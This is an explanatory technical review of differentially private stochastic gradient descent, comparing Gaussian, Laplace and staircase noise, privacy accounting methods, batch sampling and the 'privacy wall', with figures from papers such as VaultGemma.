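# Choosing the noise in differentially private gradient descent: which distributions beat the Gaussian, and when

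## How noise makes gradient descent private, and what "optimal" noise means

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a machine-learning model so that it reveals little about any single training example. At each of thousands of steps, ordinary stochastic gradient descent draws a random batch of examples, computes a gradient for each (the rate at which the error on that example changes with each of the model's parameters), averages the gradients, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. DP-SGD also caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the capped gradients. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) gave the method its standard form with Gaussian (normally distributed) noise, which most implementations since have kept. The noise protects the data but makes the model less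 accurate, so researchers have looked for noise of another shape, size or arrangement that gives the same protection with less loss of accuracy.

### Why a trained model can leak its data

Training raises the probability that a language model assigns to the text it learns from. For some sequences that probability becomes very high, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) calls memorisation. Someone who supplies the beginning of such a sequence can sometimes get the rest back word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered two entire books, including *1984*, almost verbatim from the commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

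Personal data can leak in the same way. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) added 800 e-mail addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 fine-tuning examples, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They fine-tuned four small language models on this data, then prompted the models with the text that had preceded each value. After ordinary training, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B reproduced at least half of the values that had appeared ten times. When the gradients were clipped but no noise was added, reaching that level took 50 repetitions for LLaMA and 20 for Gemma-2. With both clipping and noise, at a privacy setting of ε = 5, the attacks recovered nothing from any model, even at 50 repetitions. This result covers only the attacks tested. DP-SGD's formal guarantee protects single training examples, and it is far too weak to rule out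 extraction of a value that appears in fifty of them.

The protection makes the model less accurate. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used DP-SGD for the whole pretraining of a language model with one billion parameters. They tested about a million samples of its training text and detected no memorisation, while every non-private Gemma model showed some. But the model scored 51.8% on ARC-E, a set of school science questions, and 11.2% on the trivia test TriviaQA, while the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size scored 71.3% and 39.8%. Part of that gap probably comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe, but they still judged their model to be only about as good as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

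### The guarantee

Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In DP-SGD, the output is the trained model. At ε = 1, one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, apart from the slack δ. The factor is 148 at ε = 5 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, a common setting in research on image classifiers. The pair (ε, δ) is called the privacy budget.

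Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, points out that the same slack δ allows either a guarantee that weakens gradually in rare cases or one that exposes a record completely with probability δ. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ well below one divided by the number of records.

Some papers define neighbours by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an algorithm that is (ε, δ)-private for additions and removals is (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-private for replacements (Steinke, 2022, *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*). "ε = 2" may therefore mean quite different protection in two papers that define neighbours differently.

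The amount of noise needed for the guarantee depends on the sensitivity of the released quantity, which is the most that adding or removing one record can change it. For a vector, the sensitivity depends on which norm measures the change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. For a vector with d coordinates, the ℓ1 norm can be up to √d times the ℓ2 norm.

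### The training step

A trainer could in principle add noise once, to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues reject this because nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can move the end result of a long training run, and noise sized for the worst conceivable case would destroy the model. They bound each example's influence inside every step instead. With N records, a sampling rate q, a clipping threshold C, a noise multiplier σ and a learning rate η, one step runs as follows:

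1. Put each record in the batch independently with probability q. The expected batch size is B = qN.
2. Compute the gradient g_i of the loss for each record i in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: if its ℓ2 norm exceeds C, shrink it to length C and keep its direction. In symbols, clip(g_i) = g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖).
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each of the d coordinates.
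5. Divide by B.
6. Move the parameters by η times the result, in the direction that lowers the loss.

Clipping makes the privacy calculation possible. A raw gradient can have any length, but after step 3 one record changes the sum by at most C, so the sum has ℓ2 sensitivity C. Steps 5 and 6 use only the noisy sum, and such post-processing cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, whatever the learning rate.

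VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch size of about 518,000 sequences. If C = 1, the noise added to the sum of the clipped gradients has a total length of about 0.614 × √(10⁹), or 19,400, across a billion coordinates. Dividing by the batch size reduces this to about 0.04, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. With a batch size of a thousand, the noise would have been about 19 long, far longer than the average clipped gradient.

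### Adding up the privacy loss

An observer who sees an output o can ask how much better one dataset explains it than a neighbouring one. The logarithm of the ratio is the privacy loss:

L(o) = log( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ), with o drawn from M(D).

L is a random variable because the output is random. A large positive value is strong evidence for D, and a value near zero is almost no evidence either way. If L can never exceed ε, the algorithm satisfies the guarantee with δ = 0. More generally, Steinke shows that the algorithm is (ε, δ)-private exactly when the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)) is at most δ for every pair of neighbours. For one Gaussian release with noise multiplier σ, the worst-case L is normally distributed with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². It has no upper limit, so Gaussian noise always requires δ > 0.

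A training run releases thousands of noisy sums from the same data, and their losses accumulate. This is composition. The probabilities of independent outputs multiply, so their logarithms add, and the simplest rule follows at once:

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T.

The δ values add up too. If δ must be zero, no rule better than adding exists in general. Steinke proves this with k releases under Laplace noise (a two-sided exponential distribution), where some outcomes reach the full sum of the ε values. These outcomes occur only when all k noise values are positive, which has probability 2^(−k), less than one in a million for twenty releases. An analysis that can ignore such rare events can give a much smaller total.

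The standard tool for such an analysis is the Rényi divergence. For two output distributions P and Q and an order α greater than 1, Mironov defines it as

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_{x∼Q}[ (P(x)/Q(x))^α ].

The order α determines how much weight rare, large privacy losses get. The divergence approaches the average privacy loss as α approaches 1, and the worst-case loss as α grows without limit. For each fixed α, the bounds for single steps add up over the run, even when each step depends on the outputs of earlier ones. Training steps have this dependence because every gradient depends on the current parameters.

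To return to the familiar budget, write D_α for the total over all steps. Then the run is (ε, δ)-private with

ε = min over α > 1 of [ D_α + log(1/δ)/(α − 1) ].

The average of e^((α−1)L) equals e^((α−1)D_α), so by Markov's inequality the probability that L exceeds ε is at most e^((α−1)(D_α−ε)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the expression in brackets. Every order α gives a valid bound, so we take the smallest. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of this conversion and of a tighter one.

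For Gaussian noise, the divergence per step is α/(2σ²). With σ = 20, δ = 10⁻⁵ and batches that always contain the whole dataset, one step gives ε ≈ 0.24, with the minimum at α ≈ 97. A hundred steps give ε ≈ 2.5, with the minimum at α ≈ 11. Adding the per-step values would give ε = 24 and a δ a hundred times larger. The tighter conversion lowers 2.5 to about 2.2, and an exact calculation from the distribution of L gives 2.0, about a fifth below the original figure for the same noise.

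Random batches bring a further and often much larger saving. A record that is absent from the batch cannot affect the step, and an attacker does not know which records were present. If one step is (ε, δ)-private with respect to its batch, Steinke's subsampling theorem gives, with respect to the whole dataset,

ε′ = log(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), δ′ = qδ.

Sampling helps most when each step is already fairly private. At q = 0.01, it reduces a step's ε from 1 to 0.017, a factor of nearly sixty, but it reduces an ε of 5 only to 0.9.

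An accountant is a procedure that combines noise, sampling rate and number of steps into one total. The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues tracks averages of e^(λL) for different λ, which amounts to tracking Rényi divergences of order λ + 1. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, it gives ε ≈ 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best general composition theorem of the time. Without sampling, the formula above gives an ε above 400 for the same noise and number of steps.

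These savings depend on sampling the batches at random in the way the privacy analysis assumes. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), De, Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that they shuffled the data and went through it in order, but calculated the privacy guarantee as if they had sampled independently. They describe this mismatch as common. Sinha and colleagues built a close approximation of independent sampling into their data pipeline.

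### Noise design as an optimisation problem

With a way to compute the budget, one can state precisely what "the best noise" means. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PLRV-O*, write it as the problem a practitioner actually has: choose the noise distribution that

maximises U(noise, training settings), subject to ε(noise, training settings, δ) ≤ ε*,

where U is the usefulness of the final model, for instance its test accuracy, and ε* is the permitted budget. Nobody has a formula for U. One learns its value by training a model and testing it, so a direct search over distributions is hopelessly expensive, and designers optimise a substitute.

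The usual substitute is distortion, the average size of the noise. Gilani, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Noise Distributions for Differential Privacy*, fix the distortion and minimise the loss of privacy. For a single released number with sensitivity s, they look for the distribution P that solves

minimise over P the largest D_α(P ‖ P shifted by t) for |t| ≤ s, subject to E[cost(Z)] ≤ a fixed limit,

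where Z is the noise and the cost might be Z² or |Z|. The shift t stands for the effect of one record. If the noise looks almost the same after a shift, the output says little about the record. Mathematically this is a far better problem than maximising U, because it is convex once one restricts it to a finite family of shapes. But it concerns distortion, and a noise that wins on distortion still has to show in a training experiment that the model improves.

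The optimal noise depends on the measure of distortion, the number of releases, the dimension, the norm that bounds one record's influence, and whether batches are sampled.

The best noise depends on how distortion is measured, even in the case most favourable to the Gaussian, where a quantity with very small sensitivity is released very many times. Gilani and colleagues cite an earlier result that the best noise in this case is Gaussian if distortion is measured by the squared size of the noise, and has another shape for other measures.

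The number of releases affects which noise is best because it changes the best order α. In the example above, the best order fell from 97 for one step to 11 for a hundred, and it tends towards 1 over thousands of steps. With a single release, the noise must therefore guard against rare, large privacy losses, whereas over a long run the average loss per step matters most. Gilani and colleagues find that the best noise shape for a single release differs from the best for thousands, and that still other shapes are best in between. They count training a machine-learning model among the cases with thousands of releases.

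The total length of the noise grows with the dimension d as σC√d, while the clipped gradients stay within length C. De and colleagues showed that well-tuned large networks still beat the small specialised ones, so several authors had been too pessimistic in concluding from this growth that large models suit DP-SGD badly. Dimension can also affect which shape of noise works best. When the output is a single number, the noise must hide a shift of up to C. When a record's influence spreads evenly over a billion coordinates, each coordinate shifts by only about C/30,000, and noise that hides a large shift well may not hide a tiny one well.

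The norm used to measure sensitivity can settle the choice of noise regardless of the distribution's shape. The guarantee for Laplace noise depends on ℓ1 sensitivity, and the guarantee for Gaussian noise depends on ℓ2 sensitivity. Yang and colleagues point out that this makes Laplace noise hard to use in large models. Clipping in the ℓ2 norm can leave the ℓ1 sensitivity √d times larger, which makes the guarantee too loose to be useful, while clipping tightly in the ℓ1 norm removes most of the gradient.

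Finally, sampling changes which distributions an attacker has to tell apart. Without sampling, the attacker must distinguish the noise from a shifted copy of it. Sampling replaces the shifted copy with a mixture that is shifted only with probability q. A noise shape that is optimal without sampling may therefore not be optimal with it, and every new shape needs a privacy accountant that handles the mixture correctly.

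### What a fair comparison requires

Papers on new noise distributions often report a smaller standard deviation than the Gaussian's. That figure means little on its own, because anyone can shrink the noise at the same privacy level by lowering C. The size of the noise affects privacy only relative to C. The procedure described in *Lap2* (2026) therefore computes the privacy budget as if C were 1, then multiplies the noise variance by C².

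The effect on training is nearly as simple. De and colleagues divide the whole noisy sum by C and let the learning rate absorb the factor. The step then moves the parameters by

ηC/B · [ Σ clip(g_i)/C + σξ ],

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. If every gradient in the batch is longer than C, then clip(g_i)/C is just the direction of g_i, and C has vanished from the bracket. In that case, as *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) notes, dividing C by any factor and multiplying η by the same factor leaves the step exactly as it was. On a grid of clipping thresholds and learning rates, the best accuracies lie along a diagonal where the product of the two is constant. *DP-KFC* (2026) shows the same diagonal, in a wider band, for a method that evens out the gradients before clipping. With optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each update by the size of recent ones, *Automatic Clipping* (2022) proves that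 the threshold cancels out altogether, provided that the clipping rule scales every gradient in proportion to C.

C's only real effect is to determine which gradients get clipped. A high threshold preserves the differences in length between examples' gradients but leaves short gradients weak relative to the noise. A low threshold clips nearly all gradients to the same length, which biases the average. The best threshold may differ between noise distributions.

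Suppose someone tests a new noise at C = 0.1 against the Gaussian at C = 1, with the same learning rate. If most gradients are longer than 1, the two runs take steps of very different length, and the comparison measures step length more than noise. Using the same C for both does not fix this, because a learning rate that suits one noise may not suit the other, and thresholds in different norms are not in the same units. A fair test holds the budget, the definition of neighbours and the sampling scheme fixed, tunes C and η separately for each noise with equal effort, and uses comparably tight accountants for both. The accountants matter because a difference in their tightness can exceed the gain from better noise. Over ten releases, the optimised noise of Gilani and colleagues lowered ε from 1.74 to 1.62, about 7%, which is less than the difference between the simple and the tighter conversion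 in the example above. They avoided this problem by using the same precise accountant for every distribution.

Weak baselines can produce larger false gains. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, De and colleagues raised the best accuracy at ε ≈ 8 without extra data from 71.7% to 81.4%. They kept the Gaussian noise and changed the batch size, network, data augmentation and tuning. A new noise distribution that beats an untuned Gaussian run by five points may therefore be no better than the Gaussian once both are tuned.

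The injected noise adds to the difficulty by making results vary from run to run. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) retested eleven private training methods whose inventors had claimed record results. All eleven reproduced in their original settings, but only seven fully kept their advantage on other datasets or networks. Problems among the methods that fell short included results from a single run and too narrow a set of test tasks. Bao and Bindschaedler recommend running the new method and its baseline repeatedly in pairs and applying a statistical test to the differences.

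## Gaussian noise: how the default is calibrated

Gaussian noise is practical for DP-SGD because its privacy guarantee depends on the ℓ2 norm, the same norm Abadi and colleagues use to clip gradients. Its density also depends only on the length of the noise vector, so it favors no direction. The Gaussian is the only distribution with both this symmetry and independent coordinates, so a program can generate the symmetric noise by drawing each coordinate separately.

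The symmetry simplifies the privacy analysis. Suppose one record shifts the sum by a vector of length C. Only the noise along that vector affects how easily an attacker can detect the shift, because the noise in all perpendicular directions has the same distribution with or without the record. Measured in units of C, a problem in a billion dimensions therefore reduces to telling apart two normal distributions with means 0 and 1 and the same standard deviation σ.

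Gaussian noise also makes the total privacy loss of repeated releases easy to calculate, because the loss from each release is normally distributed and independent normal variables add up to another normal variable. In *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out that the total loss has a complicated distribution with truncated Laplace noise or staircase noise (whose density falls in steps). The Gaussian has also been proved optimal when the number of dimensions is very large, but it probably became the default because it is convenient.

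### The classical formula and the exact condition

For a single release, the classical rule sets

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Its proof requires ε < 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, found two places where the proof wastes noise. It demands that the privacy loss exceed ε with probability at most δ, which is more than the guarantee requires. It then bounds that probability with an approximation to the tail of the normal distribution. They replaced both steps with an exact condition. Gaussian noise is (ε, δ)-private if and only if

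Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below t. The first term is the probability of an output whose privacy loss exceeds ε. The second subtracts e^ε times the probability of those same outputs under the neighbouring dataset, which the definition of privacy allows for free.

The condition cannot be solved for σ by hand, but its left side falls as σ grows, so a binary search quickly finds the smallest valid σ. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical rule gives σ = 4.84 and the exact condition gives σ = 3.73, which reduces the variance by 41%. In Balle and Wang's experiments, exact calibration always reduced the variance by at least a third.

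For large ε, however, the classical rule adds too little noise. Balle and Wang prove that σ must be at least 1/√(2ε) for practically all relevant values of δ, and a rule that shrinks σ in proportion to 1/ε must eventually set it below that bound. With δ set to 10⁻⁵, the classical rule still holds at ε = 8, but the true δ is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ at ε = 10 and 0.0015 at ε = 20, which is 150 times the permitted value. Zhao and colleagues list twelve papers that used a classical formula at settings where it does not provide the stated guarantee.

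Balle and Wang also shrink the noisy vector towards zero, which reduces the error and does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The reduction is large when someone releases a single vector with many coordinates. In DP-SGD, shrinking every noisy sum by the same factor is equivalent to lowering the learning rate, so tuning the learning rate already gives the same benefit.

### Less noise through better accounting

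Take again the run of 100 full-batch steps at σ = 20. Zhao and colleagues give the rule for combining Gaussian releases. Divide each release's sensitivity by the standard deviation of its noise, square the results, add them up and take the square root. The answer is the signal-to-noise ratio μ of a single Gaussian release that is exactly as private as the whole series. Here

μ = √100 / 20 = 0.5,

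so the run is as private as one release with σ = 2. The rule also covers runs in which σ changes from step to step. With 1/σ = μ, the exact condition at ε = 2 gives

δ = Φ(0.25 − 4) − e² · Φ(−0.25 − 4) ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁶.

Mironov notes that each level of Gaussian noise gives a curve of (ε, δ) guarantees. The same 100 steps are also private with ε = 1 and δ ≈ 0.007, or with ε = 3 and δ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The table compares how much Gaussian noise four accounting methods require for the same privacy target, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ over 100 full-batch steps. The differences show how much noise better accounting has saved.

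| Method of accounting | σ needed |
|---|---|
| Classical formula for each step, then add the ε and δ values | 286 |
| Classical formula for each step, then the strong composition theorem of 2010 | 155 |
| Moments accountant, with the simple conversion to (ε, δ) | 25 |
| Exact condition for the combined release | 20 |

The noise falls by a factor of 14 while remaining Gaussian. Most of that reduction came with the moments accountant. For full batches, better calibration cannot reduce the noise below the level in the last row.

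With sampled batches, the privacy loss is no longer normally distributed, so the simple rule for μ does not apply. Numerical accountants instead compute the distribution of the privacy loss for one step on a fine grid, combine it with itself once for every step, and calculate δ from the result. In *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace the development from strong composition through the moments accountant to these numerical methods. They note that all of them assume the attacker sees the model after every step, although trainers usually release only the last one.

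Liang and colleagues prove that the privacy loss of the final model can stop growing with the number of steps, even when the loss function is not convex. The proof assumes that the gradient changes at a bounded rate and that the trainer projects the parameters back into a bounded region after every step. Trainers usually don't have a useful value for that rate in a large neural network, so this analysis has not replaced the standard privacy accountants.

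### Sampled batches and the "privacy wall"

With sampled batches, the attacker has to tell pure noise from noise that is shifted only with probability q. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, write the Rényi divergence of one step as

g_α(σ, q) = D_α( (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²) ‖ N(0, σ²) ).

For a whole number α, the binomial theorem turns this into a sum:

g_α(σ, q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ_{k=0..α} (α choose k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)).

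Without the exponential factors, the terms would add up to 1 and the divergence would be zero. The factors for k = 0 and k = 1 equal 1, so only the terms from k = 2 onward contribute to the divergence. The weight of the k = 2 term contains q². With plenty of noise, this term dominates and the divergence is close to αq²/(2σ²). At q = 0.01, the divergence per step is then about 10,000 times smaller than with full batches.

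The terms with large k have tiny weights q^k, but their exponents grow with k², and at low noise the exponential factor outweighs the small weight. With q = 0.01 and α = 10, the full sum exceeds the simple approximation by only 4% at σ = 4. At σ = 1, the full sum is 0.038, about 77 times the approximation of 0.0005, and nearly all of the excess comes from the last term, k = 10.

The last term dominates once α exceeds roughly 1 + 2σ² ln(1/q). For q = 0.01, this threshold is α ≈ 148 if σ = 4, but α ≈ 10 if σ = 1. For a target of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the ideal order is about 24. At σ = 1 the privacy loss at that order is too large, so the accountant has to use a lower one, where the conversion term log(1/δ)/(α − 1) is large. At α = 10 this term alone adds 1.3 to ε, however short the run. Sampling protects a record by hiding whether it was in the batch, and if the noise is too weak, some outputs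 reveal whether it was.

Sander and colleagues call the resulting jump in ε a "privacy wall". They lowered σ and q together, so that the signal-to-noise ratio of each step stayed the same. For σ above 2, ε hardly moved. Below 2 it rose steeply, and below about 0.5 no meaningful guarantee remained. On the safe side of the wall, they approximate the budget by

ε ≈ η² + 2η·√(log(1/δ)), with η² = q²T/(2σ²).

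Here η denotes a signal-to-noise ratio over the whole run, not the learning rate. For the earlier example with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, this gives ε = 1.23, close to the moments accountant's 1.26.

### Trading noise against batch size and steps

Under this approximation, doubling the batch size and taking a quarter of the steps leaves ε unchanged. So does doubling both the batch size and σ, as long as σ is already well above 2. If σ is below 2, doubling both lowers ε sharply without changing the noise in each averaged gradient, though it doubles the computation per step. Sander and colleagues argue that this is why the best earlier results used very large batches and a σ between 2 and 4. A blind search over batch sizes tends to end up with σ just large enough to avoid the sharp rise in ε.

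Sander and colleagues also used the rule to tune with less computation. On the ImageNet image dataset, they searched for good settings at a batch size of 128, with σ scaled down to match, and then ran the best settings once at the full batch size. With ordinary Gaussian noise, accuracy at ε = 8 reached 39.2%, compared with the 32.4% that De and colleagues had reported and the 30.2% that Sander and colleagues got when they tried to reproduce that result.

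Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, measured the noise relative to the clipping threshold C along this trade-off. They trained an image classifier with about 2 million parameters for 80 epochs (passes through the data) and a language model with about 30 million parameters for one epoch, with ε = 8 throughout. The last column of the table gives the length of the noise in the averaged gradient, divided by C. The averaged clipped gradient itself can be no longer than C, apart from small effects of random batch sizes.

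| Task | Batch size | Steps | σ | Noise length / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10) | 64 | 62,500 | 0.58 | 12.9 |
| | 1,024 | 3,906 | 1.07 | 1.5 |
| | 5,000 | 800 | 1.98 | 0.56 |
| | 25,000 | 160 | 4.14 | 0.23 |
| Language | 128 | 4,578 | 0.40 | 17.0 |
| | 1,024 | 572 | 0.46 | 2.4 |
| | 4,096 | 143 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| | 16,384 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The language model's batch size grows by a factor of 128, but σ rises only from 0.40 to 0.60, because a σ much below 0.4 would ruin the privacy guarantee at any batch size. The noise in the averaged gradient therefore falls almost as fast as the batch size grows. For the image classifier at large batches, σ is above this lower limit and grows roughly with the square root of the batch size, so each doubling of the batch removes less noise than it does for the language model.

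The best results came at batch sizes of 5,000 to 10,000 for images and 1,024 to 4,096 for language, compared with a few hundred at most without privacy. At these sizes, the noise was 0.4 to 2.4 times as long as C. Larger batches make the gradients cleaner, but with a fixed number of epochs they leave too few steps to learn much. Gaponov and colleagues stress that their theory does not explain where the optimum lies, and the language results come from single runs. Throughout these experiments, the privacy noise was at least 26 times as large as the ordinary randomness of the batches, so it determined the quality of the gradient.

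The learning rate in DP-SGD should decrease as the noise increases. Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, modelled private training as a continuous random process and derived how its outcome depends on ε. Halving ε roughly doubles σ, and if the learning rate stays fixed, the error that the noise leaves at the end of DP-SGD training grows fourfold. The best learning rate for DP-SGD is proportional to ε, so it should halve when ε does.

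A variant of DP-SGD that uses only the sign of each noisy gradient coordinate takes steps of the same size regardless of the noise, and its best learning rate hardly depends on ε. In experiments with logistic regression on film reviews and programming questions, the optimiser Adam behaved like this sign-based variant. According to the theory, DP-SGD and the sign-based method reach about the same final error when the learning rate is well tuned at every ε.

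This is another reason to tune the DP-SGD learning rate separately for each distribution when testing new noise. The comparison is less sensitive to the learning rate with Adam.

### How little noise could suffice

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) examines how small σ can get before privacy collapses. It considers one epoch in which the trainer shuffles the data and splits it into M batches. The standard worst-case attacker knows everything except whether one particular record took part, and can subtract all the other gradients, leaving one noisy number per batch. These M numbers are all pure noise unless the record took part, in which case one of them, in an unknown position, is shifted up by 1/σ standard deviations.

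The attacker can simply look at the largest number. Among M standard normal values the largest is typically a little below √(2 ln M), so a bigger shift tends to stand out. From this Ertan and van Dijk prove that if

σ < 1/√(2 ln M),

an attacker facing even odds can tell whether the record took part with a success rate of at least about ½ + ¼·(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)). For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390, the threshold is 0.29 and the success rate is at least 72%. With independently sampled batches, the attacker's proven advantage over guessing shrinks to 63% of that, because a record has a chance of 1/e of missing every batch. The threshold falls very slowly with M. It is still 0.17 at 23 million steps.

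The theorem confirms that the wall does not come from loose accounting. Ertan and van Dijk also conclude that DP-SGD cannot combine strong worst-case privacy with high accuracy, but their evidence for this is weaker. With noise exactly at the threshold and batches of 128, their CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy after 25 epochs dropped from 82.2% to 43.4%. But they used optimiser settings tuned without noise, and the best learning rate depends on the noise. With batches of 512, the private model reached 61.9%, even though σ was slightly higher. De and colleagues got 81.4% at ε ≈ 8 with much larger batches and proper tuning.

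The threshold is also low. A run exactly at the threshold has an ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 219 after 25, so a useful guarantee requires much more noise. The calculation depends on how fast the Gaussian's tail falls, so it doesn't give a minimum for noise from other distributions.

Two other papers from 2026 reduce the Gaussian noise by changing how records enter batches or by calibrating more exactly. Under independent sampling, some records take part in many more steps than others, and those records determine the privacy guarantee. In *Less Random, More Private*, Dong and Özgür (2026) instead have every record take part in exactly k of the T steps, chosen at random. They prove that this scheme is optimal in the limits of very low and very high noise, among schemes that draw each record's steps independently of the other records and have the same average participation.

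Exact accounting for this scheme would have to cover every possible choice of k steps, so δ is estimated by simulation. In more than 60 realistic configurations, the scheme needed up to 9.6% less noise than independent sampling when σ was low, and about the same when σ was high.

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, study a related scheme that puts each record into one random step per epoch. For E epochs of M steps they bound the success rate of any attacker who has to decide, at even odds, whether a record was in the training data:

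success rate ≤ ½ + ¼·√( (1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1 ).

The term e^(1/σ²) − 1 measures how much one Gaussian release would reveal about the record if the attacker knew which step used it. The formula divides this term by M because the attacker doesn't know which of the M steps in an epoch used the record, and it multiplies together the factors from each epoch. It can be solved directly for σ, which gives σ ≈ 0.72 for 390 steps per epoch, 10 epochs and a permitted success rate of 60%.

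They also computed the exact success rate of the best attack in the worst case. In their main experiments, calibrating to this exact value required 13% to 20% less noise than using the formula. That reduction raised accuracy by 0.43 to 2.38 points across an image network, a linear classifier and a language model on two tasks. A new noise distribution that cut the standard deviation by a similar amount could bring roughly similar gains.

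Better accounting can barely reduce the noise this scheme needs. No accountant that uses only M, E and σ can certify less noise than the exact value, and the noise level from an existing numerical accountant already gave test accuracy within 0.06 points of that obtained with the exact value. Hiding the intermediate models would not help in general, because Ertan and van Dijk construct a training problem in which the final model alone leaks as much as their worst-case analysis allows. Any further improvement requires assumptions about the loss, another way of forming batches, or a different noise distribution.

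### Gaussian noise in current practice

Large private models still use the Gaussian. When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google added independent Gaussian noise at every training step and used a numerical accountant to certify ε ≤ 2 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). According to *VaultGemma*, the same document could enter the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

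VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 is close to the wall. Its dataset of 13 trillion tokens makes about 13 billion sequences, and each batch contained roughly one in 25,000 of them. If the sampling ran over the whole set, the approximation of Sander and colleagues would give ε ≈ 0.14, while the certified value is 2.0. Doubling both the batch size and σ would leave the noise in each averaged gradient unchanged and should lower ε considerably, but it would also double the computation in a run that already occupied 2,048 specialised processors. The noise in VaultGemma's averaged gradient had a norm of only about 0.04C, far below the range where the small models of Gaponov and colleagues did best, so their optimum does not apply to a run of 100,000 steps.

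The loss of accuracy also appears in the model's factual claims. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored generated texts by the share of their claims that were correct. On scientific topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size and 39.1% for the much older GPT-2. On topics in artificial intelligence, the figures were 43.2%, 51.9% and 27.7%. GPT-2's low score on the AI topics may reflect its age. As with the earlier benchmarks, Gemma 3's newer training recipe probably accounts for part of its lead.

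Most research on private optimisers also leaves the noise unchanged. Gaponov and colleagues compared four optimisers, including Muon, which evens out the strength of an update across directions before applying it. They used the same gradient clipping and Gaussian noise for all four. At their best batch sizes, the language models trained with these optimisers finished within 0.25 of each other in test loss. Without privacy, Muon and plain gradient descent differed by 0.9 at the smaller batch sizes that worked best for them.

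## The best noise for releasing one number once

In the simplest case, releasing a single number once, other distributions do much better than the Gaussian. Suppose the number can take any real value and has sensitivity 1, meaning that one record can change it by at most 1. For any other sensitivity, the same noise works when scaled by that sensitivity.

### Laplace noise and the staircase

Laplace noise has the density f(x) = (ε/2)·e^(−ε|x|), and its mean absolute value is 1/ε. If a record shifts the number by t, the attacker compares f(x) with f(x − t):

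f(x) / f(x − t) = e^(ε(|x − t| − |x|)) ≤ e^(ε|t|) ≤ e^ε.

The privacy loss never exceeds ε, whatever the output, so the guarantee holds with δ = 0. This is pure ε-privacy.

Geng and Viswanath (2012), in *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, proved that Laplace noise is not the best choice for pure privacy. The best density looks like a staircase. It has a flat central step between −γ and γ with height

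a = (1 − e^(−ε)) / (2(γ + e^(−ε)(1 − γ))).

Further steps of width 1 follow on both sides, each lower than the last by a factor of e^ε. A shift of at most 1 changes the density by at most one step, so the ratio of the original density to the shifted one stays within a factor of e^ε.

The best value of the step parameter γ depends on how one measures distortion. Choosing γ = 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)) minimizes the mean absolute value of the noise. At ε = 5, γ is 0.076, and 92% of the noise falls within 0.076 of zero, compared with 32% for Laplace noise.

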